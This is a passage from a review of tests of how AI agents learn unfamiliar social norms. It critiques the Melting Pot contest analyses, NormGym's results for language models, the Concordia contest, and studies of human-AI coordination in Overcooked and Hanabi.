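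Tešić and colleagues compared the layouts' score predictions with those of three other predictors that used the demands as inputs. These were a linear regression and two black-box methods, XGBoost and TabPFN, which can find complicated patterns but don't explain them in terms of abilities. For most entries, all of these did better than guessing the entry's average score every time. XGBoost and TabPFN were slightly more accurate than the layouts and the linear regression.

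For several entries, neither the layouts nor the other predictors explained the scores well. Tešić and colleagues therefore based their discussion of abilities on entries with an $R^2$ above 0.25, for which the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

### What the profiles seem to show

Entries with higher overall scores had higher base chances. Tešić and colleagues infer that the leaders did well where a scenario made no social demands. They suggest that the leaders may have been generally competent, or that some teams, including teams with trained agents, may have specialised in situations where cooperation brought no advantage.

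Some lower-scoring entries had clearly higher inferred abilities for convention following and reciprocity than some higher-scoring ones. Differences in teaching, forgiveness and time pressure were too small or uncertain to separate the entries. On this evidence, the contest ranking is a poor guide to which entries followed conventions best, but the inferred abilities need more checking before they can replace it.

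When a demand is present, its ability takes the place of one copy of the base chance, so the expected score changes by a factor of $\theta_j/\rho$. Taking logarithms makes this clearer:

$$\log \Lambda_i = 7\log\rho + \sum_{j=1}^{7} \delta_{ij}\,\log\frac{\theta_j}{\rho}.$$

This is a regression that starts from the base chance. It distinguishes abilities by how much an entry's score rises or falls when a label is present, relative to the same entry's scores elsewhere. Tešić and colleagues object to using regression coefficients as measures of ability because the coefficients depend on which tasks are in the test, but the same objection seems to apply to their own model.

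The relation between base chance and overall score is also less surprising than it sounds. An entry that scored twice as high as another in every scenario would have a base chance and abilities about 10 per cent higher, even if its advantage had nothing to do with the absence of social demands. To find out whether an entry does relatively badly when a demand is present, one has to compare its ability with its base chance.

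The table does this for two entries, the winning team's entry 3 and a lower-placed team's entry 17, using the average estimates from Tešić and colleagues' appendix. The expected scores follow from the equations above. They are rough and assume that Tešić and colleagues rescaled all the entries' scores in the same way.

| | Winner's entry 3 | Lower-placed entry 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |
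| Convention-following ability | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Reciprocity ability | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Visitor ability | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Expected score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Expected score with convention following only | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Expected score with reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Expected score with convention following and visitor | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Entry 17 has the higher ability for convention following, but the two entries should score about the same where that is the only demand. If the focal players are also visitors, as newcomers facing a local convention usually are, the winner should score nearly twice as high. Entry 17's higher ability means only that it loses a smaller fraction of a lower score. For reciprocity, however, Entry 17 does score higher than the winner.

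Other pairs give more support to what Tešić and colleagues say about conventions. One entry from the team they number 2 has a base chance of 0.85 but a convention-following ability of only 0.35. When convention following is the only demand, its expected score is about 0.14, lower than that of either entry in the table. So an entry can have a good general level and still do badly in the scenarios marked for convention following. It is not yet clear whether conventions are the reason.

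### What the labels are attached to

A high visitor ability score may not show norm adaptation, although Trivedi and colleagues describe visitor scenarios as a test of whether individuals can adapt to an unfamiliar culture. The winner scores 0.97 and another entry from the same team reaches 0.98, while no other team gets much above 0.75. Yet these two entries are hand-written programs that don't even adapt their choice of berry colour. More likely, they score well because they are good at avoiding the residents' beams and letting helpful bots do the work.

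The convention-following label has a similar problem. Two of the winning team's entries have nearly the same base chance, 0.82, but their convention-following abilities are 0.61 and 0.44, with uncertainty intervals that don't overlap. If these are the team's red-planting and green-planting versions, the model has scored a choice that programmers made before the contest as a difference in the ability to follow conventions. It isn't certain that this happened, but the model couldn't distinguish such a choice from an ability.

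Sanctioning is even harder to assess because it is assigned to the same scenarios as teaching. The ability that Tešić and colleagues call teaching could equally be called sanctioning. Separating the two would require new scenarios that demand one without the other, not more episodes of the same scenarios. There is also little data on either. The winner's estimate is 0.77, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.93, so it would be hard to tell whether another entry was better or worse.

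The score for a label may also reflect how well an entry plays particular games. Trivedi and colleagues list the behaviours that each contest game might bring out, and they include convention following for Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest but not for the other two games. If the labels of the final scenarios roughly follow this pattern, an entry that is bad at planting berries or cleaning rivers will look bad at following conventions, whatever the reason for its failure.

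An earlier analysis in the contest report makes this more plausible. It covered eight entries and used eight abilities, one for each of the four games and one each for resident, visitor, defence and flexibility. The model subtracted each demand from the matching ability, passed the result through a logistic function, and multiplied the outcomes together. This analysis gave the winner its low rating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but rated it highly for the visitor, defence and flexibility demands. The later analysis leaves out the games and gives the winner a low ability for reciprocity. Both low ratings may well reflect the same weakness, since the winning programs tend to defect and several Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios contain bots that reciprocate.

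The earlier layouts had an average squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.042 for guessing each entry's average and 0.012 for XGBoost. The comparison favours XGBoost somewhat, because it was trained on all eight entries, while each layout used data from only one. XGBoost relied most on whether the focal players were visitors and on whether the game was Clean Up or Territory, so the identity of the game provided information that the later models didn't have.

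Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that substrates could introduce systematic biases, which they lacked the data to model. They also accept that their demands are sparse and partly redundant, and that the method may not work on other test suites without new annotations.

### How the selection of data affects the result

Removing the demands that were associated with higher scores is harder to justify than removing duplicates. Resident, defence and flexibility were in the original 16 demands but are not among the final seven. Flexibility sounds as relevant to norm adaptation as any other demand on the list.

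Judging difficulty this way is also risky because the contest scores are relative to earlier agents. Suppose DeepMind's worst and best baselines earned 10 and 12 points in a scenario that needs flexibility. A contest entry that earns 16 points gets a normalised score of 3. In another scenario, where the baselines ranged from 10 to 30 points, an entry that earns 28 gets 0.9. The flexibility label would then be associated with high scores because the baselines did so badly at the task, and the analysis would drop the label for being too easy. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the demands they removed might represent important abilities if inverted, but they considered the data too sparse to try this.

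The $R^2$ threshold could remove the agents that researchers studying norms would most want to find. If an entry coped with every local convention and did equally well whether or not a scenario had social demands, the labels would explain almost none of the variation in its scores, and its $R^2$ would fall below 0.25. An entry that did equally badly everywhere would also be removed. The threshold is reasonable, because it makes little sense to interpret a model that can't predict anything, but it selects for entries whose scores depend on the labels.

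A full entry has 816 data points, but all 16 from one scenario share the same labels, so there are only 51 scenarios from which to estimate a label's effect. The model treats the points as independent, which probably makes the uncertainty intervals too narrow. This also weakens the above comparison of the winner's two entries.

The same repetition affects the test of the model's predictions. Tešić and colleagues used 653 of the 816 points for fitting and 163 for testing. Neither number is a multiple of 16, so they didn't divide the data by whole scenarios. If they shuffled the points first, as is usual, nearly every scenario supplied points for both fitting and testing. The accuracy figures would then show that the model can predict more episodes of familiar scenarios, which is much easier than predicting how an entry would cope with a new convention.

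The study's estimates are enough to show that entries with good overall scores can do badly in groups of scenarios that have something in common, and that a single average hides this. They are much weaker evidence that the scenarios in a group all test the social ability named in its label.

### Which conclusions the scores support

A high contest score is good evidence that a population can play these games with these kinds of bots better than the baselines could. Poor results in only one of the paired planting scenarios suggest that the visitors failed to adjust to the residents.

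Neither a high score nor a high inferred ability shows that an agent recognised a norm. For that, researchers would need further controls.

| Control | What it would help to find out |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of the best fixed policy for each scenario | Whether an agent needs to respond to the residents at all |
| Reverse the residents' convention and change nothing else | Whether the newcomer's behaviour depends on theirs |
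| Remove the residents' sanctions | Whether the newcomer uses sanctions as information |
| Let the newcomer see others punished before it has broken a rule | Whether it can learn without being punished itself |
| Give residents a common habit that they don't enforce | Whether it separates the rule from what most residents do |
| Report the residents' returns | Whether the newcomer gains at their expense |

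The paired planting scenarios already come close to reversing a convention, but a visitor that only counts berries would pass that test. Designers could avoid this by making all colours ripen at the same rate, so that the residents' behaviour would be the only reason to prefer one colour.

They could then combine this with the removal of sanctions. Let $g_{c,s}$ be the share of a newcomer's plantings that are green, where $c$ is the colour that the residents plant and $s$ shows whether they punish other colours. The effect of sanctions on how closely the newcomer follows the residents is

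$$E = (g_{\text{green,on}} - g_{\text{red,on}}) - (g_{\text{green,off}} - g_{\text{red,off}}).$$

Suppose a newcomer plants 90 per cent green among green planters who punish and 20 per cent green among red planters who punish. Without punishment, the figures are 60 and 50 per cent. The difference between the two groups is 70 percentage points with punishment and 10 without, so the effect is $70 - 10 = 60$ points, and the newcomer's choice of colour depends heavily on sanctions. If the figures were 90 and 20 in both conditions, the effect would be zero, and copying the majority would better explain the newcomer's choices. A newcomer that moves away from whatever hurts it could also produce a large effect, so the experiment should include newcomers that have only seen others punished.

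Researchers could also clear a trained agent's memory at intervals during an episode. This should barely lower the score of an agent that relies on a habit, but noticeably lower the score of one that relies on what it has learned about the residents. Agents may also need memory to find their way around, so the comparison should include episodes with their training partners.

Most of this would require records of what happened within episodes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that a lack of detailed data worsens validity problems in AI benchmarks. Tešić and colleagues have published their data and code, so others can check their conclusions against the scores. But an average over five episodes can't show whether a newcomer changed its behaviour after step 200, or whether another player had just zapped it.

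## Tests built to isolate the learning of an unknown norm

Researchers can more easily check what an agent has learned about a norm if the agent stores its guess in a form they can read. Most agents tested in Melting Pot store anything they learn about the residents in the network's memory, mixed with everything else they remember. Two agent designs keep the guess separate, one as a classifier and the other as a list of rules with probabilities. Both run in worlds built with Melting Pot's software.

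### An agent that learns what its group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues assume that sanctions are public. Whenever one player is in range to zap another, every player receives a record of who could zap whom, what the potential zapper saw and whether it fired. An agent can therefore learn from encounters it had no part in, as people learn from gossip about who got told off and why.

Each agent uses this record to train a classifier $\Psi$, which looks at what a player sees and estimates how likely the group is to punish in that situation. A single image is enough, because players' colours already show what they have been doing. The agent then receives an extra reward that depends on whether its own zaps agree with its classifier:

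$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi \ge 0.5,\\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi < 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't zap.}\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, $\beta$ is twice $\alpha$, so an agent loses more for a zap that goes against the group than it gains for one in line with it. Agents learn to comply because others, who get this extra reward for zapping in line with the group, zap them when they don't. Agents get no direct reward for complying.

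The threshold of 0.5 is easier to reach than it looks. Zaps are rare, so the training procedure gives the zaps and the missed opportunities equal total weight. As a result, a well-trained classifier outputs more than 0.5 wherever players zap more often than average. Suppose that early in training, by chance, players zap red targets at 6 per cent of opportunities, compared with 2 per cent overall. The classifier's output for red targets is then about 0.76, and every agent earns a bonus for zapping them. Players who plant red are then zapped more often, and a chance difference becomes a rule. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It also explains how a group can end up enforcing blue, which nobody prefers.

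The experiments used 20 groups in Allelopathic Harvest and ten in a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, where apples don't grow if the group cleans both kinds equally. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common berry colour covered more than half the field on average. In both games, groups with the classifier earned more total reward than groups of plain agents, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

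In further runs in the Clean Up version, agents that learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves still did better than plain agents, but not as well as agents with the full public record. This matters for comparisons with human newcomers, who rarely get a full record. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, because when it kept learning, the group's reward rose early and then fell. They aren't sure why, but one possibility is that once everyone has given up a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of that behaviour being punished and unlearns the rule. The contest team Tess-v1 had a similar problem when its agents unlearned punishment.

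Vinitsky and colleagues measured every agent in the group it had trained with, so none of these experiments used an unfamiliar population. Because the classifier is frozen, an agent from a group that punished green planters would keep zapping them in a field where the residents punish red ones, until its classifier was retrained on the new group's record of punishments. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could similarly use a database of honks to adapt to another city's driving customs, but they didn't test the idea. The classifier is still useful for diagnosis, because a researcher can show it an image of a player and see whether the agent expects the group to punish that player.

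### Inferring rules from what residents avoid

A newcomer can also learn rules without seeing any sanctions. If residents keep walking past ripe apples in someone else's territory, a rule against taking them would explain it. The agent in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) reasons this way. It assumes that everyone follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests, and it keeps a probability for each of 68 candidate rules. These include prohibitions, like the one about apples, and obligations, such as requiring a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30 per cent of it is dirty.

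After each action $a$ by a resident in state $s$, the agent updates its probability for each rule $\nu$:

$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto P_t(\nu)\,\pi(a \mid s,\nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid s,\nu) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\nu}(s,a)\big).$$

Here $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the value of the action to a resident who follows the rule. The agent computes this value by planning from the resident's position.

Suppose that walking past an apple is worth 0 to a resident and taking it is worth 1, or −2 if there is a rule against it. A resident walks past 27 per cent of the time if there is no rule and 88 per cent of the time if there is one. Each time a newcomer sees a resident walk past, its odds that the rule exists go up by a factor of about 3.3. A newcomer that starts with a probability of 5 per cent reaches 95 per cent after five such observations. If a resident then takes an apple, the probability drops to about 76 per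 cent.

Oldenburg and Tan tested this in a world that combined parts of Commons Harvest, Clean Up and Territory. One learner spent 300 steps with three experienced residents who practised up to five rules. A rule counted as learned once its probability reached 0.95. When all five rules were in force, the learner had learned an average of 83 per cent of them by the end, across 13 runs. It was much faster than agents that learn norms from rewards over millions of steps.

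But only 32 per cent of the rules the learner had accepted were real. These averages imply that it accepted about 13 rules, of which roughly nine weren't in force. Some were near-duplicates of real rules, with a slightly different threshold for how dirty the river was. Others were side effects of the residents' good behaviour. For example, the learner accepted a rule that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty, because the residents cleaned so regularly that it never observed anyone moving in those conditions.

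The learner made the opposite mistake with a rule that farmers must pay their cleaners in apples. The farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the learner's average confidence in this rule was only 0.4. Sanctions would help with both errors. If residents scolded a farmer for not paying, an observer could tell a broken rule from a missing one. Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out to study how agents learn the content of norms separately from why they comply.

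This tested the learner on an unfamiliar population, since the residents had their rules before it arrived and it initially assigned each rule a low probability. But the conditions were favourable because the real rules were among the 68 candidates, the residents planned much as the learner assumed, and the designers had given it a strong incentive to comply. If a community had a rule that wasn't on the list, the learner could at best settle on listed rules that happen to predict similar behaviour.

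In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans and a novice replaced each one that died, so the newcomers eventually became the residents. A prohibition on picking too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. This was partly because each obligation applied to only one role, so a novice had a single example to learn from.

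### NormGym's fifty arbitrary rules

Both of these designs include a component for learning norms. NormGym tests whether agents without one, mainly language models, can work out a norm they couldn't have known in advance. Li and colleagues place a newcomer in a grid world laid out as one of ten public places, such as a café, a bank or a library. Each episode has six to ten agents, including the newcomer, and each agent wears a shirt in one of three colours that mark social groups. The newcomer must complete two goals in order, such as going to the counter and then leaving, and at each step it moves one square or waits.

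A hidden norm applies to everyone. The 50 norms, which fall into four families, are deliberately pointless so that a model can't rely on customs it read about in training.

| Family | Norms | What permission depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where an agent goes | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when it moves | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
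| Coordination | 16 | Where the others are | The queue runs two steps to the right, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Who gets a shared resource | Orange shirts sit top left, green bottom left and blue bottom right |

Breaking the norm is always physically possible. The newcomer's reward at each step is its task reward minus a penalty $\lambda$ if it broke the norm. With the values that Li and colleagues chose, this is

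$$R_t = 10\,g_t - 0.1 - 5\,c_t - 20\,\omega_t,$$

where $g_t$, $c_t$ and $\omega_t$ are 1 if the newcomer completed a goal, caused a collision or broke the norm, and 0 otherwise. Completing both goals in 30 steps without a violation earns 17 points. A shortcut that takes 20 steps but breaks the norm once earns −2. An agent that knows the norm therefore never gains by breaking it, which removes the awkward case of a competent newcomer that breaks rules because it pays.

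The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are usually violations to observe. A red cross appears for one step on any agent that violates the norm. When the newcomer finishes its goals, it returns with new goals and keeps its notes. At every step, the model writes down its best guess at the norm and a confidence between 0 and 1.

Its last guess is then fixed, and Li and colleagues test it in six new episodes for each norm, three in the café and three in a layout it hasn't seen. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes the task without a single violation:

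$$\text{Joint} = \mathbb{1}[\text{both goals completed}]\;\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_t \omega_t = 0\Big].$$

An agent fails if it stands still, which breaks few rules but leaves the task undone, or if it takes every shortcut, which completes the task but breaks the norm.

### What the models and people scored

The table gives the main results in per cent. The planner that knows nothing of the norm takes the shortest path to each goal.

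| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layouts | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its prompt | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Norm-blind planner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Humans, best result per norm on 25 norms | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

Four smaller open models reached at most 4 per cent. The leading models did almost as well in a new layout, so what they had learned wasn't tied to particular squares in the café.

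Which model did better depended on the kind of norm. In the café, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on access norms at 69.4 per cent. Opus 5 led on coordination norms, by 66.7 per cent to 20.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol led on allocation norms, by 48.5 to 30.3. The overall gap of 11 points between them could be chance. Each model learned each norm once, and the three café tests of that norm all used the same guess, so the 150 episodes may carry little more information than 50 independent ones. The standard error would then be about 7 points. The much larger gap between GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the norm in its prompt is hard to explain by chance.

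The human result doesn't show that people generally outperform Opus 5, because Li and colleagues report only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, an average of four people per norm, and 22 of the 25 norms (88 per cent) were mastered by at least one person. The average person's score could be anywhere between 41 and 88 per cent. If every person had a 41 per cent chance of mastering any given norm, at least one of four people would master it about 88 per cent of the time. If everyone could master the same 22 norms and nobody could master the other three, the average person would score 88 per cent. The trial does show that people can solve the tasks, which is all Li and colleagues wanted it to show.

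They also trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, one for each norm, for a million steps. Without penalties, the simpler of two network types completed every task in the café. With penalties, its task success fell to 10.7 per cent and its joint success was 8.0 per cent. It waited on more than half of its steps, and in about a fifth of test episodes it only waited. Moving had often been penalised, and the networks seem to have learned to move less without learning which moves to avoid. Their input also included little beyond the current state and the previous move, which makes norms that depend on earlier events harder to learn.

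### Which rival explanations the controls exclude

A model might score low only because it can't follow a rule reliably. Stating the norm in the prompt tests this. In the café, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 56 points below perfect without the norm and gains about 47 points when given it, so most of its difficulty is in finding out the rule.

Li and colleagues build each test so that the shortest route breaks the rule. If nobody may leave through the bottom door, for example, the newcomer's seat is next to that door. This makes it less likely that a high score could come from luck or from a habit that happens to suit the norm, and it is why the norm-blind planner scores zero. However, the planner represents only one fixed habit, and a more cautious habit might do better.

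Copying is harder to exclude. Every resident obeys the norm in the test episodes, and although the newcomer's written guess is fixed, the newcomer can still watch the residents and remember what happened earlier in the episode. A newcomer with a useless guess could therefore follow everyone else out through the left door. Running the tests with a blank guess would show how much of the score comes from copying.

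Li and colleagues did test copying during the learning phase. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave all the residents an extra habit that nobody punished, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and did worse on two, both of which forbade a particular door. According to the main text, it never mistook the habit for the norm. According to the appendix, however, in one of the two cases the model interpreted the pauses as a sign of queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

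This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't simply copy, but the test was easy. Copying is most likely when the evidence for the real rule is weak, and the test used only norms the model had already mastered. None came from the coordination family, where it did worst. The language models that Wynn and colleagues tested did copy unenforced habits.

### Whose mistakes the models learn from

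To track how the guesses changed, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each one from 1 to 7. Thirty people checked a sample and agreed with about 70 per cent of the ratings, but they saw the model's rating and reasons first, which probably made them more likely to agree. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties.

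The guesses improved most after the model's own violations, less after it saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents mustn't move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without penalty, but the model kept its guess until it was penalized itself. A learner like the one Oldenburg and Tan built would probably have dropped this guess after a few of those moves. The human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or on a mixture of watching and their own mistakes.

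However, part of this difference may come from the prompt. The model receives a written record of its last ten steps, including whether it was penalised, and of up to five earlier steps at which it was penalised. The record includes the other agents' positions but not their penalties, which appear only as red crosses in the current image. Unless the model mentions a cross in its reasoning, it has no record of it one step later. An agent with this record would learn more from its own mistakes than from others' even if it attended equally to both. Li and colleagues could test this by adding other agents' penalties to the record. The models' neglect of compliant behaviour is harder to attribute to the prompt, since the record shows where the others moved.

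The models also invented rules. Opus 5's final guesses often contained four or more rules, and 43 per cent of its rules had no basis in the actual norm. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a route agents should take to the exit and areas they should avoid. The Bayesian learner made the same kind of error. Joint success doesn't penalise invented rules as long as the newcomer can still complete its task, so an agent can pass while avoiding part of the café for no reason.

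Training helped only slightly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, within one family at a time. They tried four training exercises: picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted move, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and a mixture of the last two. The mixture worked best, raising joint success from zero to 13.7 per cent (7 of 51 episodes).

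When the model trained only on judging other agents' moves, its accuracy at that exercise rose from 53.4 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 79.9 per cent. This version still scored zero in the full test. One reason may be that each exercise presents a single moment with the relevant history attached, whereas the full test requires the model to form a guess and revise it over 200 steps. The comparison between exercises isn't quite fair, because the version trained only on judging didn't get the preliminary training on successful episodes that the others did. All the trained versions revised their guesses very little after seeing what happened to other agents. A larger model might benefit more from the exercises.

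### What NormGym gives up

Li and colleagues isolated the learning of a norm by simplifying most of the setting around it. The norm never changes during an episode, and the residents are path-finding programs. The software, rather than any resident, detects every violation, marks it publicly and deducts the points, and it would do so even if the newcomer were alone in the café. A forbidden doorway is therefore much like a dangerous one to the newcomer, except that the newcomer can also see others being penalized there.

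The prompt also states that a red cross means someone has violated the social norm, and instructs the model to infer the norm. So the newcomer, unlike the new employee in the care home, doesn't have to recognise disapproval for itself. It also can't sanction anyone, so NormGym doesn't test the enforcement side of normative competence.

Unlike the Melting Pot contest ranking, NormGym reports how the newcomer affects the residents. Communities with weaker models took longer to reach their goals and earned less reward. These losses come mostly from the newcomer obstructing the residents, though, because the norms themselves don't protect anyone.

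### The 2024 contest in language

After their 2023 contest, the Melting Pot organisers moved to Concordia, a simulator in which players describe in words what they want to do and a language model, called the game master, decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 Concordia contest, which kept the division into substrates and background populations. It also kept the two kinds of scenario, with the agents under test in the majority (resident mode) or in the minority (visitor mode). The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it, such as the agent's memory and the way it prepared information.

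The five games involve choosing a pub with friends, haggling over fruit, deciding whether to join a strike, negotiating an alliance between two villages, and taking part in a reality show made up of social dilemmas. To rule out the free riding that scores well in some Clean Up scenarios, the organisers designed most of the scenarios so that an agent does well only if it finds arrangements that also benefit others.

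The entries averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best). Only five clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the 14 held-out ones, so overfitting remained a problem.

Before the contest, the organisers tagged each game with the abilities they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in games tagged with persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring entries also had low inferred ability to discourage antisocial behaviour, and Smith and colleagues name persuasion and norm enforcement as particular weaknesses.

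With only five games, it is hard to separate these abilities from the games. In the published list, only the reality show is tagged for convention following, so a low score for that ability could mean that the agents were bad at the reality show. Discouraging antisocial behaviour applies to the reality show and the strike, and persuasion applies to everything except haggling. The same problem affected the analysis of abilities in Melting Pot. The agents did worse in two particular games, and poor norm enforcement is a plausible explanation, but something else about those games could also have caused the low scores.

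The final round shows how much an agent's rating depends on the unfamiliar co-players it meets. The five best entries and the baseline played against one another. The entry that had ranked first in the previous round came last of the six, and the winner had previously ranked fourth.

Concordia also differs from NormGym in what agents have to learn. Gemma 2's training data almost certainly included text about strikes, bargaining and keeping promises, so an agent that behaves well in these games may be applying customs it had already learned. The contest therefore tests whether agents can apply social knowledge in a new situation, but provides little evidence about whether they can learn an unfamiliar rule.

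### How the tests compare

The table compares these tests with Melting Pot.

| | Melting Pot | Public-sanctions agent | Bayesian rule learner | NormGym | Concordia contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets an unfamiliar group? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where the group's rules come from | Habits that designers trained or scripted | Learning within the group | A set of rules the residents start with | One hidden, arbitrary norm | Background characters and familiar customs |
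| Who sanctions | A few bots, and any player with a beam | The agents themselves | Nobody | The software, automatically | Players, through words and actions |
| Can researchers read the agent's guess? | Usually not | Yes, from its classifier | Yes, as probabilities | Yes, in words | Only indirectly, from logs |
| Control for copying unenforced habits? | No | No | No | Yes, on eight norms | No |
| Does the agent enforce norms? | It can, but the score doesn't isolate this | Yes | No | No | In some games |
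| Main measure | Focal players' reward | Group reward and agreement on one option | Share of rules found, and share of accepted rules that are real | Task completed with no violation | Normalised score and ranking |

In their comparison of benchmarks, Li and colleagues mark Melting Pot as interactive and multi-agent, but not as social or normative, and not as having arbitrary rules or sanctions. This is fair for most of the suite, because a visitor rarely meets residents who punish a particular act. It slightly underrates Allelopathic Harvest, where groups can settle on any of three colours and players can punish one another.

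Melting Pot does have something that NormGym lacks, which is a reason for norms to exist, because its players can free-ride on one another.

Researchers could combine the two by using the agents of Vinitsky and colleagues as residents. Agents from separate training runs settle on different colours, so they would form several communities with different norms on the same map. A newcomer that writes down its guess at the norm, as in NormGym, could visit each community. Researchers could then compare the guess with the residents' classifiers. They could also check whether the newcomer stops planting the wrong colour and whether it zaps the players that the residents would zap.

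## From populations of bots to human societies

Melting Pot's designers hope to learn something about how AI systems will get along with people by studying games among artificial agents. Agapiou and colleagues divide AI research into work on capabilities, which mostly tests systems on their own, and work on AI's effects on society, which often starts after a system is in use. Capabilities researchers could look for social problems much earlier if they tested their agents in simulated societies. The suite is named for an analogy between the mixing of two populations and immigration, in which people from many cultures settle in the same place.

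Leibo and colleagues explain the aim with the example of a fleet of self-driving cars. The manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a few among many human drivers or most of the traffic, and the mix could change from one day to the next if a competitor recalls its cars. The fleet therefore has to do well in many kinds of situations where drivers depend on one another. It must cope with unfamiliar drivers, "who may well be human", and traffic must still flow if every car behaves the same way.

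These are modest claims, and Agapiou and colleagues still want to measure what happens when people use AI systems in the real world. But a good score with bots is several steps short of showing that an agent can adapt to a human society. An agent that copes with new bots may not cope with people in the same game. If it does, it may still fail among groups of people with their own norms, and then in a society whose institutions make and interpret rules.

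### From new bots to human players

Agents can coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners even when those partners learned in the same way. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four agents spread out to four different destinations, which they can do in 24 ways. Agents trained by a standard method scored 990 with their own training partners but only 77 with agents from other runs of the same method. Kang and colleagues' method penalises practice partners for entering certain states, so that they learn different ways to do the task. Agents that practised with these partners scored 982 with familiar partners and 957 with unfamiliar ones. When 40 people played a cooking game with the agents, scores were generally lower than when the agents played with each other.

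That game, Overcooked, is the usual choice for tests with people. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for each dish they deliver. Carroll and colleagues used it in 2019 to study coordination between people and AI, and released recordings of people playing in five kitchens. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues tried to prevent overfitting by training an agent with partners from separate training runs, including copies saved early in training, when they still played badly. This exposed the agent to a range of habits and skill levels without any human data.

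Later studies support this approach. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 59 people played with an agent trained with varied simulated partners and with one trained only with itself. Most preferred the first agent, and they delivered more dishes with it in every kitchen but one.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, come closest to testing whether artificial partners can stand in for people. They compared their own training method with five others by having the agents play with unfamiliar agents, then with programs trained to imitate recorded human play, and finally with 73 people. Their method, which varies the game's kitchens as well as the partners, had the best average score in all three tests, and people rated it the most adaptable. Tests with bots therefore identified the best method for playing with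 people, at least in this game. But if scores with people were unrelated to scores with bots, the same method would still come first with people one time in six. Comparing how all six methods ranked with bots and with people would give better evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could identify from their agent's memory whether an artificial partner came from early, middle or late in training. For human partners, the classifier's estimates loosely matched the experience they reported. In one kitchen, the agent's choice of pot depended on its artificial partner's skill. So the agent adapts during a game to how well its partner plays, which is different from adapting to what the partner permits.

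An agent may score well with people in Overcooked without adapting to them. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents fail with new partners there mostly because the partners lead them into situations they never met in training, and concluded that the game isn't suitable for testing coordination with strangers. An agent could do better with people simply because it has trained on more of the game's situations.

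People may also dislike an agent that helps them score well. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, studied this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and can give only limited hints. They measured how well eight agents played with other agents, then asked 241 people what they thought of the eight as teammates. The table shows average scores, out of 25, for four of the agents.

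| Agent | With a copy of itself | With agents of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 |

Of the eight agents, Other-Play had the best score with agents of other kinds, but Siu and colleagues included it because people had rated it poorly in earlier studies. In their own experiment, the score a person and an agent achieved together only weakly predicted whether the person liked the agent. An agent's ability to work with other kinds of agents was a better predictor, which gives some support to Melting Pot's use of unfamiliar co-players. However, one of the eight agents played at random. It scored badly with everyone and presumably nobody liked it, so including it may make the relation look stronger than it is among competent agents.

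Liking matters here because a norm depends partly on what others approve of. A newcomer who earns well while annoying everyone hasn't fitted in.

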